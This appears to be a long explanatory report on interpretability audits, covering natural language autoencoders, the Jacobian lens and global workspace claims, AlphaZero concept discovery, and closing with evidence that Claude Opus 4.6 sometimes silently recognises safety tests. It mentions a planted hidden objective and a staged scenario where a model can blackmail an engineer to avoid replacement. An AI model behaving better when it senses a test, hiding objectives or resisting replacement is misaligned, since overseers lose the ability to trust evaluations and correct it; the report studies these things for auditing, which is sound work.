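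When the team applied the reward for accuracy throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. Even applying it briefly made the NLA less likely to mention injected concepts. Because a judge can check only claims about the text, such a reward could also encourage the summarising that Anurin criticised.

More training does not reliably help either. All of Bazzani and Mossing's scores rose during the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions got worse at revealing how the model solved mathematics problems and when a book was written. Someone who picked the version with the best reconstruction score would have ended up with a worse tool for those purposes.

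### Four checks on one claim

Anthropic used an NLA to investigate why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the model replied in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker long before it replied. An auditor who wants to rely on a claim like this should ask for four things.

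The first is a comparison with close but false alternatives. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language in five conversations, each of which had switched to a different language. The descriptions kept mentioning the language of the eventual reply, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. That rules out a verbalizer that names languages at random. A harder test would include users whom the model answers in Ukrainian or Polish, and check whether a reader without the transcripts can match the descriptions to the users. The reconstructor's score should not decide the result, because the reconstructor rarely detects a single wrong word.

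The auditor should also test how well a strong language model can guess the user's native language from the prompt alone. The prompt mentioned vodka, which could have suggested Russian. When the team replaced vodka with champagne, the model still answered in Russian. Vodka is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the prompt may contain other cues that a reader might find as easily as the NLA did.

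Training a second verbalizer differently would show whether the claim depends on how the first was trained. Two NLAs trained on the same guesses from Claude could share the same mistakes, just as the Gemma Scope autoencoders shared a random seed. The second should have a warm start from another source and, if possible, should not begin as a copy of the same model. Agreement between the two would be the strongest evidence where the reader of the prompt could not have made the same claim, since two verbalizers can agree because both are summarising the text.

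Finally, the auditor needs an intervention whose result could contradict the claim. The auditor could change "Russian" to "Spanish" in the description, rebuild the activation from each version, and add the difference to the original activation. A reply in Spanish would be only moderate evidence, because the added vector might promote Spanish words directly. A change in something the edit did not mention, such as the currency the model uses for prices, would be more convincing. The same edit should have no such effect in conversations where the model has no reason to guess where the user comes from.

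The team reports no text-only baseline, second verbalizer or intervention for this case. But the descriptions led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. They searched the training data and found matching examples, a kind of confirmation that auditors seldom get. Those examples explain the behaviour whether or not the model ever represented the user as Russian.

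## The J-space claim: which representations a model can put into words

A natural language autoencoder can invent details because a trained language model writes its descriptions. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, involves no writer. It calculates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, and ranks them. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the method at Anthropic in July and used it to make three claims about Claude models:

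- The lens finds words that the model is ready to say.
- The representations behind those words do causal work in the model's reasoning.
- Together, these representations form a global workspace.

The last claim draws on a neuroscience theory that many specialised processes run in the brain at once, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared store that all of them can read. The team takes no position on whether a model experiences anything.

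### From an activation to a list of words

Suppose a researcher slightly changes the residual stream at one token in a middle layer. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final residual stream at that token and at later ones. If the change is small, its effect is roughly proportional to its size, and a matrix called the Jacobian describes it. The J-lens averages this matrix over pairs of positions in 1,000 short texts:

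J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over all t′ ≥ t

Here h(t) is the residual stream at token t in the chosen layer, and h_final(t′) is the residual stream at token t′ in the last layer. Each layer has its own J. The model produces its output by normalising the final residual stream and multiplying it by a fixed matrix W, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The lens does the same with Jh:

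scores = W · norm(J h)

Each row of WJ is the J-lens vector v for one token, and tokens with a larger dot product v·h rank higher.

Averaging separates a concept from its use in one prompt. In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model's representation of a spider makes the output "8" more likely. Across many other texts, the same representation should mostly make "spider" more likely, so that is the word the lens returns.

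The older logit lens leaves out J and treats a middle-layer activation as if it were the final one. The two lenses agree in late layers, but in earlier layers the logit lens often gives fragments. For a question about the colour of Mars, it gave "vah" and "valea" in layers where the J-lens gave "color". The team also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts that each required a known but unspoken intermediate concept. The J-lens did better on all six, though only modestly on two.

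The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so an unrestricted sum of J-lens vectors could reproduce any activation. The team therefore allows only a few vectors at a time, usually no more than 25, and only in positive amounts:

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k, with every a ≥ 0 and k ≤ 25

The J-space is the set of all points of this form. An activation's J-space component is the point in this set nearest to it, and the remainder is the rest of the activation. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in most of the experiments, about 25 vectors were typically active. They explained at most 10% more of the variance than the same number of random directions.

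### Thoughts the model can report

In one test, the team asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the model answered "Soccer". When the team replaced the "Soccer" vector with the "Rugby" vector, the model answered "Rugby". The paper acknowledges that some link of this kind is expected, because the lens selects directions for their effect on output.

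In a second, more informative test, the team told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. While the model was reading this message, they added the vector for a word such as "lightning" to its activations. In most trials the model named the injected concept, but only when it reached the point in its answer where it reported the thought, so the injection did more than make it say the word.

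The team then looked for content that the model could not report. They built a vector for each concept without using the lens, by taking the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about lightning" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space component held only 6% to 7% of the variance in these vectors. Injecting that component made the model report the concept almost as often as injecting the J-lens vector itself. Injecting the remainder rarely did, even at several times the strength. The model can therefore fail to name a concept even when most of what distinguishes it is present in the activations.

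### From spider to ant, and from France to China

The team tested whether the model reasons with these representations by swapping unspoken intermediate concepts. For the question about legs, they measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" vectors an activation contained, exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the predicted answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

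Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer directly, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer. This addresses the concern that the "ant" vector might already contain some "6".

A shared store should also supply the same information to different tasks. When the team replaced "France" with "China", the model answered questions about France with China's capital, language and continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, features this example, but it is one of the most successful cases. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps worked at normal strength, and 101 worked at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked and none of the 48 number swaps did. The model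 may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the vectors for number words may not match the representations it calculates with, but the swaps can't show which explanation is right.

The team also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token across a band of layers, except those for words the unaltered model was about to say. The strongest version of this reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification, grammar judgments and finding answers in a passage. On translation, summarising, open trivia questions and writing sonnets, it fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems held up much better when the model could write out its steps.

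Anthropic's summary describes removing ten vectors as deleting the J-space "entirely", but more than twenty are typically active. A simpler explanation for the results is that the removal may have damaged the model's ability to write. The tasks it could still do mostly involve choosing among options or copying text, while those it failed mostly require it to produce words of its own. Although the removal spared the words the model was about to say, it could still affect words the model would need later. But predictions on ordinary text changed much less than accuracy on two-step questions, which suggests that the removal did more than damage the model's ability to write.

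### How much the method guarantees

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and others have objected that a method built to find content a model can put into words cannot test whether that content is special. The lens picks out directions that affect which words the model outputs, so we would expect those directions to affect its output.

The best reply comes from experiments that start with representations built without the lens. For the two-step questions, the team built each concept's representation by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept through different clues and asked different questions about it. They then split each representation into its J-space component and the remainder, and swapped each part separately. They also swapped the remainder while holding the relevant J-space content at its original values, so that later layers could not write the new concept back into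 the J-space.

| What the team swapped | Naming a chosen item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space content held fixed | 0% | 6% |

Naming counted as a success if the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs. The two-step questions counted as a success only if the new answer was the most likely output.

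The naming column is weaker evidence than it looks, because swapping the remainder was almost guaranteed to leave the word unchanged. The remainder is at right angles to the word vectors that make up the J-space component, and by the definition of a J-lens vector, a small change at right angles to it has no average effect on its word's score. The result was not completely guaranteed, since the swaps were large and took place in particular contexts.

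The two-step questions are a better test because the answer is a different word from the swapped concept. The definition of the lens doesn't require the model to find a country's capital by using the representation that would make it say the country's name. The J-space component held only 10% to 15% of the variance in these representations, yet swapping it changed the answer more than twice as often as swapping the remainder did. This supports the claim that J-space content causally affects the model's answers, at least for this kind of question. An even harder test would compare the J-space component with an equally small component chosen by a rule unrelated to words.

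### Is it a workspace?

The strongest evidence for a workspace is that the model needs J-space content for some uses of a fact but not for others. The team gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space while it read the question. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text.

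"Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates in all of these tasks, so an auditor who sees a word there cannot assume that the model is using it for the task. The result also complicates the French example. Removing a French neuron from a small Pythia model made it worse at predicting French text, but swapping the word for a language inside Claude did not disrupt its writing in that language. One model could contain both kinds of representation, and each would support a different claim about how the model represents French.

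The team also tested for signs that the network broadcasts J-space content. In the middle layers, the next processing block amplified J-lens vectors about ten times as much as random directions, but did not amplify the output directions of individual neurons. The team also identified a small group of attention heads that copy J-space content between tokens. Disabling these heads reduced the rate at which the model reported injected thoughts from 54% to 9%, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads did not reduce it.

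The evidence for "ignition", the sudden commitment to one interpretation that the theory predicts, is less specific. When the team blended the input vectors of two country names, activations began to settle on one country or the other about a third of the way through the network. The part of the activations outside the J-space also did this, but somewhat later and less sharply. The experiment therefore shows that the model commits to an interpretation, but not that this commitment is specific to the J-space.

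The team does not claim to have found the whole architecture that the theory describes. They did not identify separate specialist modules, and the broadcast happens in a single pass through the layers rather than through recurrent loops. They also don't know what causes a representation to enter the J-space. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* makes a similar point, that the lens finds variables but reveals little about how the model computes them.

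Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes commentaries it invited from outside experts. One of these, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, is by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory behind the experiments. They call the finding a landmark and set out two requirements, global availability and self-monitoring.

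The swaps and the broadcast tests are evidence about availability, but the evidence for self-monitoring is weaker. When the team told the model not to think about something while copying a sentence, "damn" appeared in the lens in 82% of trials and words beginning with "fail" in 93%. In the version of the model before it was trained as an assistant, the rates were 30% and 17%. Anthropic's summary suggests that Claude seems to notice its own lapse, an interpretation the paper calls speculative. The forbidden concept appeared in nearly every trial, so there were hardly any successful trials for comparison, and the words might be a reaction to the instruction itself.

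### What outsiders have repeated

Outsiders cannot run these experiments on Claude, but Anthropic released code for the lens and helped set up a demonstration on open models at Neuronpedia. The sharing site Hugging Face hosts ready-made lenses for specific models in a folder called *Jacobian Lens*. The tutorial *The Jacobian lens* reports that all six readouts it tried on an open model with 0.8 billion parameters succeeded. It did not repeat the swaps, and it cautions that nobody knows whether such a small model has content as rich as Claude's.

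Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) ran a larger test in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, applying the J-lens to five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. In each model, they found a band of middle layers where the lens's output was readable. They also swapped concepts using vectors derived with their own method, which changed models' answers in the predicted direction.

*R-lens* (Blank and colleagues, 2026) revises the J-lens. The J-lens team had found almost nothing readable in the first third of the network and could not tell whether the early layers lacked such content or the lens failed to detect it. The R-lens gives fewer incoherent words in early layers and sometimes finds concepts that the J-lens never shows. Its directions for intermediate concepts also have larger causal effects. The J-lens therefore seems to have missed at least some readable content in the early layers.

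These studies support the claim that the lens identifies words for concepts that don't appear in the model's output and, to some extent, the claim that those concepts have causal effects. The evidence described above for broadcast and selective use comes from Claude models, so the workspace claim has had much less independent testing.

### Concepts longer than one token

The J-lens has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, so it has no single vector for anything that takes several tokens to write. It shows "black hole" as "black" at best, which could also be the start of "black coffee". Averaging the vectors for "black" and "hole" doesn't help, because "hole black" would have the same average.

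Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tried two extensions. One, the template lens, builds a vector for each of about 12,700 words from passages in which that word would come next. It can show "photosynthesis" where the J-lens shows only "phot", and it worked about equally well on concepts of one to four tokens. But someone has to choose the vocabulary in advance, and the lens sometimes shows the answer instead of the intermediate step.

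Their oracle lens uses a language model trained to propose whole phrases. When Haiku 4.5 read a message from a user who had taken a dangerous dose of a painkiller, one proposed phrase was "this dosage be toxic". The method resembles a natural language autoencoder, except that its reconstructor learns the vectors for phrases beforehand and then stays fixed. The team suspects this makes invented details less likely, because the reconstructor can't adapt to them, but they don't report a direct test.

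Gong and colleagues' Concept Lens needs less preparation:

1. It takes first tokens from the J-lens, such as "black", and asks the model to complete them, with the original prompt as context.
2. It puts each candidate into a fixed text that asks the model to remember the concept and then states that the capital of France is Paris.
3. It averages activations from the sentence about Paris and subtracts the usual background, which leaves a vector for the candidate.
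4. It ranks the candidates by how well their vectors match the original activation.

To check the vectors, the researchers split ordinary single-token words in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port". The vector derived from the fragments matched the J-lens vector of the right word, out of 500, at least 98% of the time. Simpler ways of combining the fragments matched it at most 66.8% of the time.

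On 2,400 prompts with a hidden multi-token concept, Concept Lens placed the right concept in its top ten in 36.6% of cases on average, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. With the R-lens supplying the first tokens, Concept Lens's figure rose to 54.5%. These scores count success at any layer in the band, so an auditor reading a single layer should expect lower scores. Most failures occurred because the right concept was never among the candidates. When the researchers added it, it reached the top ten in 80.2% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the model.

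The proposals draw on the prompt, so a capable model could guess many of them from the text alone, as with verbalizers. The final ranking is more useful to an auditor because it depends on the activation. In one example, a model answered "Noor is the youngest" to two nearly identical puzzles, one of which contained a contradiction. The lens showed "contradiction between the statements" only for the contradictory puzzle.

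### What a list of words leaves out

Even with longer phrases, a readout is a list of concepts without the relations between them. An auditor who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" can't tell what the model represents as true of spiders. "Fake" appeared while Claude read a staged blackmail scenario, but an auditor can't tell from the word alone what the model represented as fake. In Chalmers's terms, the lens offers conceptual rather than propositional interpretability.

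A concept can also be missing from the lens while the model is using it. The team gave Sonnet 4.5 text broken into lines of similar length. The model continued the text with line breaks in about the right places, which requires tracking line length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Replacing any number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties did not change the line breaks. When the team asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens at 20 positions, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. An auditor who relied on the lens while the model was writing would have wrongly concluded that the model was not tracking length.

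Sparse autoencoders give a rough idea of how much lies outside the J-space. At most about 15% of their features lined up with a few J-lens vectors, after the team excluded features that mainly trigger the next word. Many of the others concerned syntax and formatting, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation. But the list of features depends on the autoencoder, and people labeling the features could miss anything without a familiar name.

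The lens is therefore better for finding signs of a problem than for ruling one out. In the auditing game's model with a hidden objective, the lens found "reward" or "bias" at the start of answers even to questions like "What is 17 times 23?". It found neither word in a version without the objective, and the logit lens found neither in the trained model. The researchers knew which words to look for, but the comparison suggests that the lens can expose a planted objective on ordinary prompts. If those words had been absent, the model might still have had the objective. As the team points out, a model trained enough on a harmful behaviour might carry it out without using the J-space, as happens with line-breaking. Finding such a behaviour would require tests that work without a name for the representation, such as those researchers have tried on chess concepts.

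## Chess concepts without names: checking what resists description

A lens or a verbalizer can only return content that words can express. Chess is a good place to look for other content, because programs have long played better than any human and may rely on ideas that nobody has named. One such program, DeepMind's AlphaZero, learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes can still recover many human chess concepts from its activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that humans lack.

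The team treats a concept as a unit of knowledge that a vector can represent. They can test a concept without putting it into words by checking whether a learner who studies examples of it gets better at new ones.

### A vector from rejected lines of play

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and the search uses both to explore continuations. The search ends with one preferred line of play and many rejected ones. Schut and colleagues assume that this preference has a reason, and that a direction in the network's activations corresponds to that reason.

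Let z⁺ₜ be the activations of one layer after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ those after t moves of a rejected line. The team looks for the vector v that solves

minimise Σ|vᵢ|, such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

where T is the length of the line. Minimising the sum pushes most entries of v to zero, which removes whatever the comparison doesn't need. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck on an answer that is only locally best. As written, a vector of zeros would satisfy every inequality, so a solver also needs the left side to exceed the right by some margin.

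Suppose the activations have two entries, the required margin is 1, and subtracting each of two rejected lines' activations from the preferred line's gives (2, 1) and (2, −1). The smallest vector that meets the margin in both comparisons is v = (0.5, 0). It gives weight only to the first entry, which is higher for the preferred line in both comparisons, because the second is higher in one and lower in the other.

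Many vectors can satisfy a single comparison, so the team added rejected lines that branch off at later moves. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them may be arbitrary. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. To favour advanced ideas, they used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move.

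### What a student network can learn

Most vectors found this way are uninteresting because they represent familiar ideas or fit only one position. To filter them, Schut and colleagues collected more positions where the inequalities hold for the same v. They call these positions prototypes, and the solution to each is AlphaZero's preferred move.

The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version on fewer than 20% of a concept's prototypes. The team trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

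As a control, the team trained the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less than when trained on concept prototypes. With prototypes, 50 passes through a small training set brought the student to a level that self-play would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations to reach. But the student trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions, so the prototypes may be better training material for chess in general, as well as for the one concept. A stricter control would train the student on one concept and test it on another.

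### Novelty against human games

The team then removed concepts that human games already contain. They ran positions from AlphaZero's and grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and those from human games 7,857. The board positions themselves spanned 728 and 730 dimensions, respectively, so more varied positions in AlphaZero's games don't explain the difference.

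For each set of games, they extracted the k main directions of the activations and measured how well these could rebuild a candidate vector. If uʰ are the directions from human games and uᵃ those from AlphaZero's, then

novelty = min over β of ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min over γ of ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖²

If the human directions leave an error of 0.30 and AlphaZero's leave 0.22 (invented figures), the novelty score is 0.08. The team kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. The two filters left about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

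A positive score means that AlphaZero's games express the vector better than human games do, even if only slightly. Some humans may still know the idea, since grandmasters might understand a plan but rarely get a chance to play it.

### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They solved these puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The team assigned puzzles to the first or last phase at random and never labelled the concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

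| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All the grandmasters improved, but the numbers are small, and the first grandmaster accounts for 5 of the 11 additional correct answers. Scores rose on eight concepts, fell on two and stayed the same on three. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but with these counts, a standard error calculated across concepts would be at least 0.3. If each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time.

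The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. All the puzzles came from a process that favours moves which are hard to find, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to distrust the natural move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that players at this level already look for unusual ideas. The study used random positions as a comparison for the student network but not for the grandmasters. Even without recruiting more grandmasters, the team could have tested each player on concepts that only the others had studied. Equal improvement on those concepts would have suggested a general change of approach.

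One concept shows why the team relied on examples. In one of its puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop from g5, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated to e3. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen later. In another puzzle, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before studying the solutions, and two of four afterwards.

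Schut and colleagues describe the concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of pieces. They admit that this description may not capture the concept, and that it is not obvious what the two puzzles have in common. They also examined how the concept's vector relates to labelled concepts and found links to gaining space and recapturing material, though these links do not define the concept.

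Outsiders can check only part of this. The puzzles are public, so another group could repeat the human test with a control. But DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's code or games, and the team withheld the players' individual answers for privacy reasons.

### New words for machine concepts

Been Kim, one of the chess researchers, has also argued for naming such concepts. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining words, or neologisms, for concepts that machines have and people lack. They argue that an existing word encourages researchers to assume that the machine's concept matches their own. Calling a neuron's concept "sentiment" can lead to this mistake, while an unfamiliar label helps researchers remember that its meaning is still open.

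Their method adds one word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the vector for that word. In one experiment, Google's open model Gemma scored its own answers, and the team trained a word on the contrast between high-scoring and low-scoring ones. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, the average score was 3.8. It was 3.2 when they asked for answers that were "extremely not" good, although the training had never used the word with "not". So the word combines with ordinary English, at least in this case.

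It is less clear whether people learned anything from it. The team noticed that the good answers were effusive and the bad ones were often refusals, but did not test that description. They say that neologisms don't settle whether an explanation reflects the model's own concept.

A follow-up provides a test. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for seven known concepts on Gemma 3 4B, then asked the model what each word meant. In what they call plug-in evaluation, they replaced the word in the prompt with the model's own description or with a synonym it had suggested, and measured

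share of the gap closed = (score with the replacement − normal score) / (score of the training examples − normal score)

| Concept | New word | Model's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

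Some descriptions worked almost as well as the word itself, but the description for frequent use of "like" lost most of the effect. A description can also score high without being accurate. Gemma described wrong answers as incomplete, with truncated sentences or random characters. Following that description would produce bad answers, but it leaves out answers that are fluent and wrong.

In the oddest result, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for the word for single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. An auditor would want to compare "lack" with other words that make as little sense in that prompt, in case any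 strange request shortens a model's answers.

The danger is that someone can use a word successfully without understanding it. For example, a person who learns that "lack" shortens answers can predict and control both models without knowing why the word works or what else it changes.

### When one direction is not enough

Schut and colleagues searched for concepts that a single vector can represent, and acknowledge that they may have missed others. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) describes representations that need at least two dimensions. For example, language models represent the days of the week as the corners of a heptagon, in order, so that Sunday is next to Monday.

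If the corners lie on a circle of radius 1, the direction from the centre towards Monday gives these values:

| Day | Value along the Monday direction |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday, Friday | −0.90 |

A probe on the "Monday" direction can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. Removing that direction would not delete the weekdays, because all seven still have different values along the perpendicular direction. An auditor who removed only the "Monday" direction and saw no damage might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the representation. The claim has to specify the whole plane and the order of the days. Auditors can then test a stronger prediction, that rotating Monday's position by two-sevenths of a circle should make the model treat it as Wednesday.

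The evidence that the circle is continuous is mixed. The 2024 study found nothing between neighbouring days in ordinary use. But when Mistral 7B processed phrases such as "very late on Monday", the activation moved towards Tuesday. This is consistent with the model representing time as a continuous circle, but "very late" might instead shift every weekday in some common direction.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), which disputes that the days are arranged in a circle, uses a control that can separate these explanations. It takes 32,799 web text excerpts that end in a weekday and replaces that last word with each of the seven days, keeping the preceding text fixed. If the context only shifts the representation, all seven days should move together, but if it rotates them around a circle, each day should move in a different direction.

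### What a dictionary leaves out

Sparse autoencoders can miss a nameless concept for another reason. They rebuild an activation only approximately, as *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) sets out, so every activation x has a remainder:

r = x − x̂

Korznikov and colleagues' ordinary autoencoders left 15% of the variance unexplained. For a dictionary that does this, the typical length of r is √0.15, or about 39%, of the typical distance between an activation and the average activation. Researchers sometimes call what autoencoders miss "dark matter", as in the title of *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024).

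The J-space experiments showed that a small share of variance can matter a great deal. Autoencoders are especially likely to miss rare concepts. If leaving out a concept adds 1 to the squared error on one token in 100,000 (invented figures), it adds only 0.00001 to the average error that training minimises. *Decoding Dark Matter* therefore proposes specialised autoencoders for rare concepts.

An auditor can test whether the remainder matters without naming anything in it. One way is to replace x with x̂ and let the model continue. If the behaviour being investigated persists, the dictionary contains enough information to produce it. If the behaviour disappears, the remainder may contain something important, but the unusual activation may also have disrupted the model. The auditor can also train a probe for a known property on r alone.

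AlphaZero's concept vectors avoid this problem because the team searched the activations directly. However, the vectors depend on AlphaZero's own coordinates. If an engineer reordered the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, AlphaZero's moves would not change, but the same concept would have a different vector.

### Carrying a vector into another model

To compare representations in two models, researchers can fit a map between them. They run the same texts through both and record pairs of activations, aᵢ from model A and bᵢ from model B. The simplest map is the matrix M that minimises

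Σ ‖M aᵢ − bᵢ‖²

on some of the texts. The remaining texts show how much of the variance in B's activations the map predicts.

An auditor who wants to carry a concept across also has to know how the sender used its vector. A steering vector v becomes Mv. A reading vector w, such as a linear probe's, has to give the same reading in both models. If M is invertible and b = Ma, it becomes

w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀ w

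Suppose M doubles the first entry of every activation and halves the second. The vector (1, 1) then becomes (2, 0.5) if it is used for steering and (0.5, 2) if it is used for reading. The cosine between these two results is 0.47, so using the wrong formula could make a sound concept appear to fail. The AlphaZero vectors are reading vectors, because the method defines them by their dot products with activations.

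A map that predicts 95% of the variance can still lose a concept that accounts for 1% of it. If B has fewer dimensions than A, a linear map from A to B has to discard some directions entirely. The auditor should therefore test the vector mapped into B on new texts where the concept varies, then intervene on B and check for the predicted change in behaviour.

Successfully reading the concept from B could be misleading on its own, because the map produces a vector in B whether or not B uses the concept. A version of B with random weights provides a null baseline. A more flexible map might fit better, but it could also compute the concept itself, as Sutter and colleagues' alignment maps did.

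Sharing a concept through examples doesn't require a map between the sender's activations and the receiver's. The chess puzzles conveyed information from AlphaZero to its earlier version and perhaps to people, for whom there are no activations to align. The word "lack" also worked in two models without anyone comparing their vectors. But neither result shows that the receiver represents the concept the way the sender does.

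### Checking the concept and checking its description

With the vector v and read access, an auditor can test whether predictions based on a nameless concept are correct. For a chess concept, someone would state in advance how often AlphaZero's preferred line extends further along v than a rejected line, in positions that nobody used to find v. The auditor would then compare the result with results for random vectors. If the positions were unrelated, the preferred line would extend further along a random vector at all ten of ten moves about once in 1,000 attempts. Successive positions are very similar, so the auditor has to measure the true rate, which could be much higher.

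An auditor who is allowed to change activations can also test whether the model uses the concept, by adding or removing v and predicting which moves will change. The evidence from the student and the grandmasters does not establish that it does, because that evidence concerns what others can learn from AlphaZero's choices.

Testing transfer needs the least access. An outsider with only puzzles and solutions can train learners on some of the puzzles, test them on the rest, and compare their improvement with that of a control group that studies other positions. Greater improvement among the learners would show that the examples share something learnable, but not that AlphaZero represents it as a single vector.

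None of these tests can confirm that a human description of the concept is right, but plug-in evaluation could show that one is inadequate. One group of players would receive only Schut and colleagues' description, another would study the puzzles, and both would then solve new ones. If the first group did worse, the description would be missing something useful. If both did equally well, a different description might still fit the same puzzles and fail on others. Schut and colleagues' description is also so broad that it would fit many strong chess moves. Testing it properly would first require specifying which good moves it excludes.

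## Claims about closed models that outsiders cannot repeat

Only DeepMind can test a chess concept against AlphaZero's activations. Most commercial language models pose the same problem, because their developers keep the weights private. Outsiders can read a developer's claims about such a model but can't repeat the measurements behind them.

One of these claims is that Claude models sometimes recognise a safety test without saying so. Anthropic built the models, the methods for reading them and most of the tests. Developers use tests to predict how a model will behave with real users, and those predictions will be too optimistic if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Someone reading the transcript can see that the model recognised a test only if the model wrote something to that effect, such as that the scenario looks staged.

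### The readings from Opus 4.6

The most detailed evidence comes from natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 on seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A language model then graded whether each description indicated awareness of being tested, and one such description was enough to flag the whole transcript.

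This procedure flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never voiced a suspicion. It voiced one in more than 5% of transcripts on only one evaluation, a staged scenario in which the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced.

For comparison, the team applied the same procedure to 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the programming tool Claude Code. It flagged two (4%), both conversations about designing evaluations. The team treats 4% as an approximate noise floor. But with only 50 transcripts, a 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation with a flagged rate just above 5% is hard to distinguish from ordinary work.

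Flagging a transcript on one description in 50 also magnifies small errors. If each description has a chance p of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, then

chance of flagging a transcript = 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

With a false alarm rate of 0.1% per description, the procedure would flag about 5% of transcripts. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97% of them. If the other 3% were all false alarms, and ordinary descriptions produced them at the same rate, the procedure would flag 78% of transcripts. The Claude Code result shows that the real rate is much lower, so it is better evidence about false alarms than the 97% agreement.

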